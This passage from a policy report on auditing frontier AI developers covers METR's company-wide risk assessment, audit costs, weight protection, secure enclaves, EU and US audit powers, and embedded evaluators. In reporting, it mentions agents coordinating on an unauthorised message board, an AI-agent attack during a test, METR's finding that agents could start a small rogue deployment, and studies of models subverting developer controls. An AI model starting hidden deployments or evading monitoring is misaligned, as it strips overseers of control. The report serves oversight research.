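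The Hugging Face case shows why an audit should sometimes expire even when no new model has come out. Any finding that OpenAI's agents couldn't communicate should have lapsed when the company replaced their shared system, although the models hadn't changed.

Deciding which changes are material is harder. Developers adjust their systems constantly, so if every adjustment cancelled the certificate, certificates would rarely stay valid for long. There is no agreed threshold yet, but a rule could begin with changes that are easy to recognise, such as giving a model internet access, removing a safeguard or starting a new internal use.

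### METR's trial at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, was a trial of company-wide access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2025) had planned to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole. Most earlier assessments had covered one model around the time of its release.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used AI agents in-house. They also shared information about:

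- the models' architecture, including whether a model could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down;
- how they monitored their agents;
- cases in which a model's written reasoning had been misleading;
- incidents that they had not necessarily made public;
- whether they had deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible, which they said they had not.

Anthropic went further and let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks, with access to internal systems, to test its monitoring of agents.

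METR's access depended on negotiated agreements. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on them, says that METR prepared a private report about each company. The public report combined evidence from all four, so readers can't see the separate assessments. For example, METR says in its summary that the monitoring systems varied in quality, but doesn't say whose were worst. Combining the evidence may have made companies more willing to share information, and METR's public chart of incidents included some that they had reported privately. But a combined report is less useful than separate ones to a customer choosing between developers or a regulator deciding which one to inspect.

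METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR says its deep access let it state this without the caveats that its earlier projects needed. Tests of the models could have shown what the agents could attempt, but to judge whether an attempt would succeed, METR needed to know how the companies used and monitored the agents internally.

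The exercise had the company-wide scope of an AAL-2 audit, but like an AAL-1 audit, it relied on the companies' word for some things, such as how they had trained their models' reasoning. METR's summary of the evidence also doesn't mention computing records, which would have helped to show whether the companies had declared all their models.

METR warned in the report that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. About seven weeks after publication, OpenAI's agents were coordinating on their unauthorised message board. It is debatable whether that was a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had started the agents itself, but the episode is a good reason to repeat such assessments more than once a year.

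### Cost, box-ticking and diverted safety staff

The estimated costs are small for a large developer. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. But Brundage and colleagues call their figures very uncertain, and the true costs may be higher. The outside investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of the company's models, and that figure excludes salaries. Automation may make audits cheaper, though auditors might spend the savings on more thorough tests.

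Voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for audits that careless companies skip. Requiring audits of every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage. Customers could also save money by relying on one good audit instead of each investigating the same model. Those savings would offset some of the audit's cost to the economy, but not necessarily its cost to the developer.

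A more serious objection is that audits can become box-ticking. Once companies know what auditors will measure, they may improve their results without reducing the risk. Standards also take years to revise, while AI models can change substantially in months. And most existing laws require a developer to have a safety policy but barely specify how strict it must be. A company could therefore write a weak policy and pass an audit by following it.

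Brundage and colleagues reply that the goals of an audit should stay fixed while the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, try to defeat the safeguards, and widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. This would make an audit harder to game, but it would also give auditors more room to be lenient, especially if the audited company chose and paid them. Some fixed requirements would therefore be useful. For example, auditors could be required to pick several past releases at random and trace each from the first test result to the final approval, which a company couldn't prepare for by rewriting its policy documents.

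One objection is that audits distract safety staff from preventing accidents. Gomez and colleagues note that frequent audits take time away from safety and engineering because they require interviews, documents, demonstrations and follow-up work. This work may fall on a few specialists who understand the system, while they are busy with a release.

Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing the areas that change fastest or carry the most risk most often, and collecting routine evidence automatically. Governance reviews disrupt technical work the least, and many developers already make time for outside model tests before a release. Automatic collection would spare staff from answering the same request repeatedly, but engineers would first have to build and secure the tools, and someone would have to check that they were working.

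## Protecting weights, trade secrets and user data during an audit

The records that auditors need to judge a developer could also help a thief or a rival. Goyal and colleagues note that companies cite trade secrets and privacy when they resist giving auditors more access. The strength of that objection depends on what might leak and how, because a safeguard that keeps a huge file inside a building can't stop an auditor from revealing a fact they remember.

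### Four things that could leak

A leak of the weights would do the most lasting damage. The developer couldn't recall a stolen copy, and the thief could keep using the model without its safeguards. The leak would add to the risk of misuse until equally capable models were widely available.

Training methods include how a company selects its data, what it rewards during training and which experiments failed. A rival that learned them could skip months of work. The loss is mostly commercial, though it becomes a public concern if the rival is careless or backed by a hostile government. Methods are also hard to keep secret, since the important part may fit on one page.

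If leaked, dangerous test findings could harm the public soonest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts of a company's tests might reveal hazardous information about specific pathogens, or weaknesses in its safeguards. Someone who obtained prompts that defeat a model's filters could use them the same day. The developer could block those prompts once it knew about the leak, but it couldn't do anything about leaked information on a pathogen.

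Users' data belongs to people who have no part in the audit. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot responds to suicidal users may need to read real conversations, and other logs contain medical histories or an employer's code. If a medical history leaks, the company can't reset it like a stolen password.

### Five routes out

If an auditor copies the weights to her own server, she has to guard them as well as the developer does, and few audit organisations could afford to. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights on its own machines. But a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could still bribe the auditor or hack her laptop. Auditors who visit several developers are especially attractive targets, because one laptop might hold findings about all of them.

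An auditor or official might also take a job with a rival, and software can't stop her from using what she remembers there. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would make it harder for staff to speak frankly in interviews. The ban on simultaneous work would prevent the same evaluator from comparing two companies directly, and it wouldn't stop her from changing employers a month later. A waiting period between jobs would address that better, though it might deter some specialists from becoming auditors.

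Someone can also learn a model's secrets without copying any files, for example by training another model on its answers (distillation). Output probabilities may be enough to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, and activations and gradients reveal more. Developers already accept some of this risk, because customers can use a public interface to distil a model or extract some of its training data.

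Finally, somebody could hack the government. On 11 February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, learned of unusual activity between an administrative account and its staff's mailboxes. It confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised. It notified Congress of a major incident 55 days later, on 8 April, and published a notice about the breach the same day (OCC, 2025). In a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April, the OCC wrote that the intruder had accessed emails and attachments, and that the agency was still determining how much highly sensitive information about banks' finances was compromised.

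The intruder reached this material through ordinary email. Even if a government stored its AI audit records securely, an intruder could get the same information from a draft that two examiners had emailed to each other.

Stolen government records can also be worth money. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged nine defendants over a scheme to hack EDGAR, its filing system, and trade on what it contained (SEC, 2019). The Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* describes the theft of thousands of filings, including companies' draft earnings reports. If a frontier developer were publicly traded, an unpublished audit finding that threatened its next release would be valuable to the same kind of thief.

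Both cases support leaving as much material as possible at the company. The government needs the auditor's conclusions and enough evidence to defend them, but it doesn't need a copy of the weights.

### Ordinary safeguards

Several of the safeguards that auditors could use are already common in other industries.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it costs the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the company's premises and devices | Files leaving on an auditor's laptop | Travel, less time, and a company that can see which files she opens |
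| An isolated test environment | Software sending data to the outside | Missing tools, and unrealistic tests of agents that normally use the internet |
| Vetted staff | Some spies and conflicts of interest | Delays and a smaller choice of experts |
| Split teams | One person learning everything | Connections that nobody is in a position to notice |
| Logged and limited queries | Rebuilding the model from its answers | Fewer tests, and a company that may learn the questions |
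| Accounts that expire | Later misuse of a stolen password | No chance to recheck a result |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not feasible at the time. Since then, a METR researcher has worked on-site at Anthropic, and outside investigators have worked on-site at OpenAI. On-site work is therefore feasible for reading records and testing a company's monitoring, but neither visit is known to have involved a white-box examination of a frontier model.

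Companies considering a merger often need to compare secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. Brundage and colleagues suggest using two of these companies' methods in AI audits. A "clean room" is an isolated place, physical or digital, for examining confidential material. A "clean team" consists of people who may see the material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, one team could examine the company's security while another examines the model.

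Splitting an audit among teams can hide a problem that spans their areas. The agents' behaviour, the design of the test and a flaw in the sandbox all contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and three teams that each saw only one of these might have reported three minor faults. A lead auditor should see every team's conclusions, even if she doesn't see all the secrets behind them.

Vetting has a similar drawback because it can exclude the person who knows most about a particular risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see. Vetting also works better against an auditor with a suspicious past than against the later hacking of an honest auditor's laptop.

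Query logs can deter distillation and help trace a leak, but a developer that can read them learns what the auditor is testing. A third party could hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of misuse.

### Sending code to the model

An auditor can use white-box methods without holding the weights if she sends her code to the developer to run. The developer first gives her a mock model with the same structure but meaningless weights, which she uses to write and correct her code. The developer then checks that the code won't copy anything it shouldn't, and runs it on the real model. The auditor receives only the agreed results, such as the scores from a lie-detecting probe.

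This arrangement would allow probes, steering and fine-tuning. It slows the audit because the developer has to review each new program, and the auditor can't improvise as freely as she could with direct access to the model. The developer also sees how her test works.

Some results would reveal the weights. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of *n* numbers, by a matrix of weights *W*. If the auditor gathers *n* independent inputs into a matrix *X* and the corresponding outputs into a matrix *Y*, then *Y* = *WX*, and she can calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. The developer would have to refuse a request for that much raw data, or limit how much data could leave.

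If a model's weights fill one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the test environment can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy out the whole file. Security staff who checked the traffic once a week would find the theft before more than 7% of the file had left. The limit also slows the matrix calculation, because the outputs in *Y* take up about as much space as the weights they reveal.

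Theft could take less than 100 days. If the file stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could compress the weights to four bits each, with some loss of quality, and get the model out in 25 days. The limit would also have to apply to all auditors combined, because ten accounts with separate limits could remove the compressed file in two and a half days. A developer couldn't impose the same limit on the servers that answer its customers, since ten million replies of two kilobytes each add up to 20 gigabytes.

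A cap on how much data an auditor can take out particularly affects white-box work because activations take up so much space. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers for each word fragment and each number takes two bytes, 10 gigabytes holds one layer's activations for 500,000 fragments. For all the layers of a 100-layer model, it holds activations for only 5,000 fragments, roughly the length of a long article. The auditor would need to analyse the activations inside the environment and take out only her results.

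A limit on the amount of outgoing data barely protects the other three assets. A training method, a set of dangerous prompts or one patient's medical history could fit in a single megabyte, so somebody has to check the content too.

### Secure enclaves and Google's pilot

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score higher than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models.

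A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the computer's operator. Trask and colleagues describe how it can protect both sides:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that outsiders can check the signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
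3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. The developer and the auditor each compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to.
4. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions.
5. Both approve the code, the enclave runs it, and the agreed results go to whoever is supposed to receive them. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

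When the code itself is secret, either side can hide parts of its program if the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as arithmetic, and none that could send data out.

In a pilot published in November 2026, Google used an enclave to let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied unused questions from a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

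This was an advance on the 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used five rows of data and GPT-2, a model from 2019. Trask and colleagues consider the pilot the first use of enclaves to protect both one organisation's frontier-class proprietary model and another's closed benchmark. They do not report how Gemini scored. The auditors saw only its outputs, so the pilot showed that a black-box test could keep the questions private but did not test white-box access.

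The guarantee was also weaker than the phrase "double blind" implies. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the computer's operator colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned the model, operated the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the certificate. Google also couldn't rewrite all of its model software to use only open components, so AVERI could neither inspect some of the code nor check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Its questions were safer than they would have been in an ordinary interface, but it still had to trust Google.

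Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would remove some of that dependence. Physical security is harder to achieve. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have made enclaves faster by giving up resistance to physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for research into tamper-proofing for this reason. A developer has unsupervised access to the chips in its own data centre, so an enclave there is weakest against the developer, the party the auditor most needs protection from. A neutral site would help the auditor, but the developer would then have to trust the site's operators with its weights, even if they arrived encrypted.

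Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing. Encryption adds less than 7% to the work of running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Trask and colleagues still have to show that their method works on larger models, since the pilot used a single chip and the biggest models need many chips connected by encrypted links.

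As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Enclaves could make white-box access easier for developers to accept. An auditor could train a probe or retrain a copy of the model inside an enclave, which would release the scores and destroy the rest. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol for running an auditor's code and data in an enclave and producing a signed record of the result. Because the protocol fingerprints the model, the record could also help expose a company that passed an audit with one model and sold another.

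*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI agent inside the enclave conduct the audit, so that no person outside the company sees its secrets. This might suit narrow questions with answers that are easy to check. For harder questions, it removes the human who could notice a mistake. In the Hugging Face investigation, people caught the AI assistants' errors because they could read the original transcripts.

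Developers also have their own reasons to invest in enclaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes using them to keep weights encrypted while a model runs, so that attackers who break into a server still can't read the weights. But an enclave protects only what stays inside it, so once an auditor leaves with a dangerous finding, its safety depends on how she stores it.

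### Confidentiality law in the United States and Europe

US federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A frontier developer's weights and unpublished training methods would normally qualify. The company can sue anyone who misappropriates them, and stealing them is a crime.

Once the government holds a company's confidential business information, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose it without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a company keeps the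 information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

These rules have gaps, and even a successful prosecution wouldn't recover stolen weights. The Trade Secrets Act refers to a person "being" an officer or employee, so it may not cover an official who reveals a secret after joining a rival. It also doesn't generally cover private auditors, so the government would have to bind them by contract or pass a new law.

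The Constitution may limit what the government can publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property. If the government had promised to keep them confidential and then disclosed them, it might owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. Before the first audit begins, Congress should therefore specify which findings the government will publish. A developer might still argue that its case was different because the audit was compulsory, while Monsanto chose to submit data in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

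Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess a risk and exercise their powers. They must protect this data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

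The deletion rule reduces what a hacker could find in a government archive, but an authority that deletes its evidence too soon can't defend its conclusions later. Developers can also use the "strictly necessary" test to dispute requests for access. A company could claim, perhaps correctly, that an auditor measuring bias in a model's answers doesn't need the model's activations. That claim would be weaker if the auditor were looking for hidden abilities, which black-box tests can miss.

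Article 78 allows some disclosure. It recognises the exceptions in the EU's trade-secrets directive, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. A regulator could tell the public that a model helps with biological weapons without publishing the prompts that showed it.

### The companies' case for refusing access

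The case for refusing auditors access is strongest when they ask for copies of the weights. A leak would be irreversible, a foreign government might pay heavily for the weights, and every additional person or server with access creates another opportunity for theft. An audit could therefore increase danger if it made a powerful model easier to steal. Companies also have duties to their users and may face limits under export-control law.

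Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who break into a company's systems to find weaknesses. An AI company that hires penetration testers can't easily claim that outsiders are unable to keep secrets.

A white-box government audit is more like a penetration test than a financial audit. Financial auditors mostly see accounts and contracts, and much of what they check becomes public anyway. A penetration tester may find a route to the weights, and a thief could use her report to follow it. But the company chooses her, sets her limits and can end the test. A government auditor would have powers that the company couldn't withdraw, and might examine all of its rivals too. Penetration testing therefore shows that contracts and technical controls can make access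 tolerable, but not that a compulsory audit would be equally safe.

Developers also trust their employees with these secrets, even though they regularly recruit researchers from one another. An employee could take far more useful knowledge to a rival after two years of improving a training method than an auditor could after two weeks of checking it. A few supervised auditors would add little to that risk.

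A developer therefore has a much weaker case for refusing an auditor who works on the developer's systems than for refusing one who wants a copy. If it objected to both, it would need to explain which secret an auditor working on its systems would expose, and why its existing controls on employees couldn't protect that secret.

### Who decides what the public sees

Protecting secrets during an audit leaves open whether the public should learn them afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some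 evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

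The companies' answers leave them considerable control. If Anthropic can approve a new evaluator's first reports, it can decide whether that firm ever becomes a trusted evaluator. Under OpenAI's approach, much depends on who defines "confidential" and "major". Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but most technology companies don't ask the public to treat the resulting report as evidence of safety.

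The hardest disputes concern facts that are both commercially valuable and important to safety. For example, a model's architecture may allow it to do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Knowing this would help rivals, as well as anyone deciding whether reading the model's chain of thought is enough to catch it misbehaving. The auditor could report that the model can reason this way without explaining how the architecture works. If the developer could remove that conclusion, readers would trust its monitoring more than the evidence justified.

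Even if the auditor has the final decision, readers need some assurance that the redactions don't change the conclusions. The auditor could give that assurance herself, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack, but she may want to be invited back. Two further checks would help:

- Before the developer sees the report, the auditor publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text. This reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the text would produce a different fingerprint. A court or regulator with both versions could then see exactly what had changed.
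- An expert who has read only the public version writes down what she concludes from it. A second expert, who has read both versions, compares her conclusions with the auditor's. If they differ on an important point, the redactions have removed too much.

The first check would also expose changes that aren't visible as redactions. METR and Redwood told readers that they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Those edits may have improved the report, but such changes can also mislead readers, for example by moving an awkward finding from the first page to the fiftieth.

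The public version of an audit report should omit details such as working attack methods and personal data. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. They also want independent mediators to resolve disputes over access quickly. The same mediators could rule on redactions by a set deadline, so that a developer couldn't delay a bad report until after releasing the model.

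More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation may matter most, because a contract can promise an evaluator complete editorial freedom and still leave the developer free to hire someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided.

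## Who would audit, and with what legal powers

An evaluator who works at a developer's invitation may lose access if she publishes something the company dislikes. A state body with legal powers cannot be shut out that way, but it may have fewer experts, and its officials may have political aims. Governments and companies have tried or proposed four arrangements.

| | State body with compulsory powers | Government testers working by agreement | Private auditors required by law | Embedded evaluators |
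|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | Illinois's SB 315, FRONTIER Act | METR at Anthropic, Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Voluntary | Enacted in Illinois, pending in Congress | Voluntary |
| Access | Up to everything an employee has | Whatever the company agrees to | Unredacted records, staff and systems (FRONTIER Act) | Close to an employee's at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
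| Expertise | Still growing, but the office can appoint outsiders | Considerable, especially in Britain | Depends on a very small market | Strong, but few people |
| Independence | From companies, but not from politics | Limited by the need for companies' goodwill | The company chooses and pays the auditor | The company chooses the evaluator and sets the terms |
| After a bad finding | Fines, restrictions or a recall | Advice, and sometimes publication | A plan to fix the problem, and possibly an emergency order | Publication, with some redactions |

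### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

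Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. An API lets customers' software query a model, so a company could have argued that black-box access and some code were enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes that argument much harder. It lists the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify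 the system's state during an interaction, which should cover reading and steering activations. The Commission can also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees.

The regulation also lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging of what the examiners do. The Commission would then need secure logs of its own.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if it makes a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

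These powers have limits. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Act doesn't set a timetable for regular audits. Articles 91 to 93 cover documents, models and remedies, but not entry to offices or interviews with staff, so the Commission may struggle to check whether employees follow written procedures. A developer could also argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only for internal research.

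The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers, but didn't say which companies received the requests.

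Published accounts describe only requests for information, so the power to examine a model's weights appears untested. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is still building the secure environments it would need to test advanced models itself.

### Government testers working by agreement

By May 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but had not gotten access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to make a company submit anything, had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company may welcome testers who can find problems its own staff have missed. The institute has unusual experience of this work, including a game in which it tried to catch models hiding their abilities.

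The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on agreements. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. The executive branch could therefore shrink or close it without Congress voting on whether it should exist. A draft bill published in June 2026 would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

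Neither body can order a company to delay a release or fix a safeguard. They can only warn the company, tell other officials or publish what they found.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts. The review would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to the broadcaster CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This would give CAISI's findings some force without requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model. But a company that didn't want federal contracts could ignore the review, and one that did might become less candid with testers if their findings could lose it a large contract.

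### Private auditors required by law

Illinois has put independent audits into law through SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, which is still pending, would create two kinds of private audit at the federal level. Both use private auditors, but they answer different questions:

- A compliance audit, once a year, would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. It would apply to "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
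- An assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. It would apply to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The IVO's assessment is meant to fail a company whose policy is weak, even if the company follows it perfectly. To pass, a company must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both.

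That standard requires more precision than any audit can provide. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at one in 400 the loss is $25 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, and the IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which is not a safety auditor's speciality. A rule that named particular safeguards and abilities would be easier to apply consistently.

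According to the bill's text on the U.S. House of Representatives website, an IVO would get timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its work, including information about risks from internal use. The access clause doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, so a developer could dispute whether an IVO needs white-box access. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which would at least reveal the dispute.

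The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report simultaneously to the company and to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to judge the plan. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident.

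The IVO could not order the company to do anything. The bill penalises a company up to $1 million a day for withholding access or missing a report, but it leaves it to regulations to specify when a company must carry out a recommendation. If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination rather than from the first alarming test, so an IVO could take weeks to reach that determination.

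The developer would choose and pay its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. However, the under secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make its reports long and hard to act on. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so it would face little risk of liability to them. An IVO might be unable to get insurance without some limit on its liability, but a cap on damages would preserve more of its incentive to be careful than this restriction does.

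The July version of the bill would also override the audit requirements in SB 315, though Trahan's redraft would leave in place any that are stricter than its own.

### What embedded evaluators have been given

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops at Anthropic, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same at OpenAI.

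Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and Anthropic would pay for it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. Accenture may do honest work, but a critical report could damage a partnership that earns it money elsewhere.

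METR is a better choice on this count. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those its own risk-assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

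Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. Removing architecture details could still hide facts that matter for safety.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training. Goodfire plans to analyse models' internals, which would be one of the first outside white-box examinations of a closed frontier model.

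Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's controls, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

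The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee isn't limited to selected resources for selected questions and can stumble on a problem that nobody asked about.

Staff also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, an apparent CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, employees who heard about the dismissals may now be more guarded. Legal protection for speaking to evaluators would help, but these agreements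 are contracts between a company and an outsider, and don't by themselves give employees that protection.

The AI Office may eventually introduce some of this in Europe. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The questions include what access evaluators need, when a company may delay publication, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators.

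### Review by the National Security Agency

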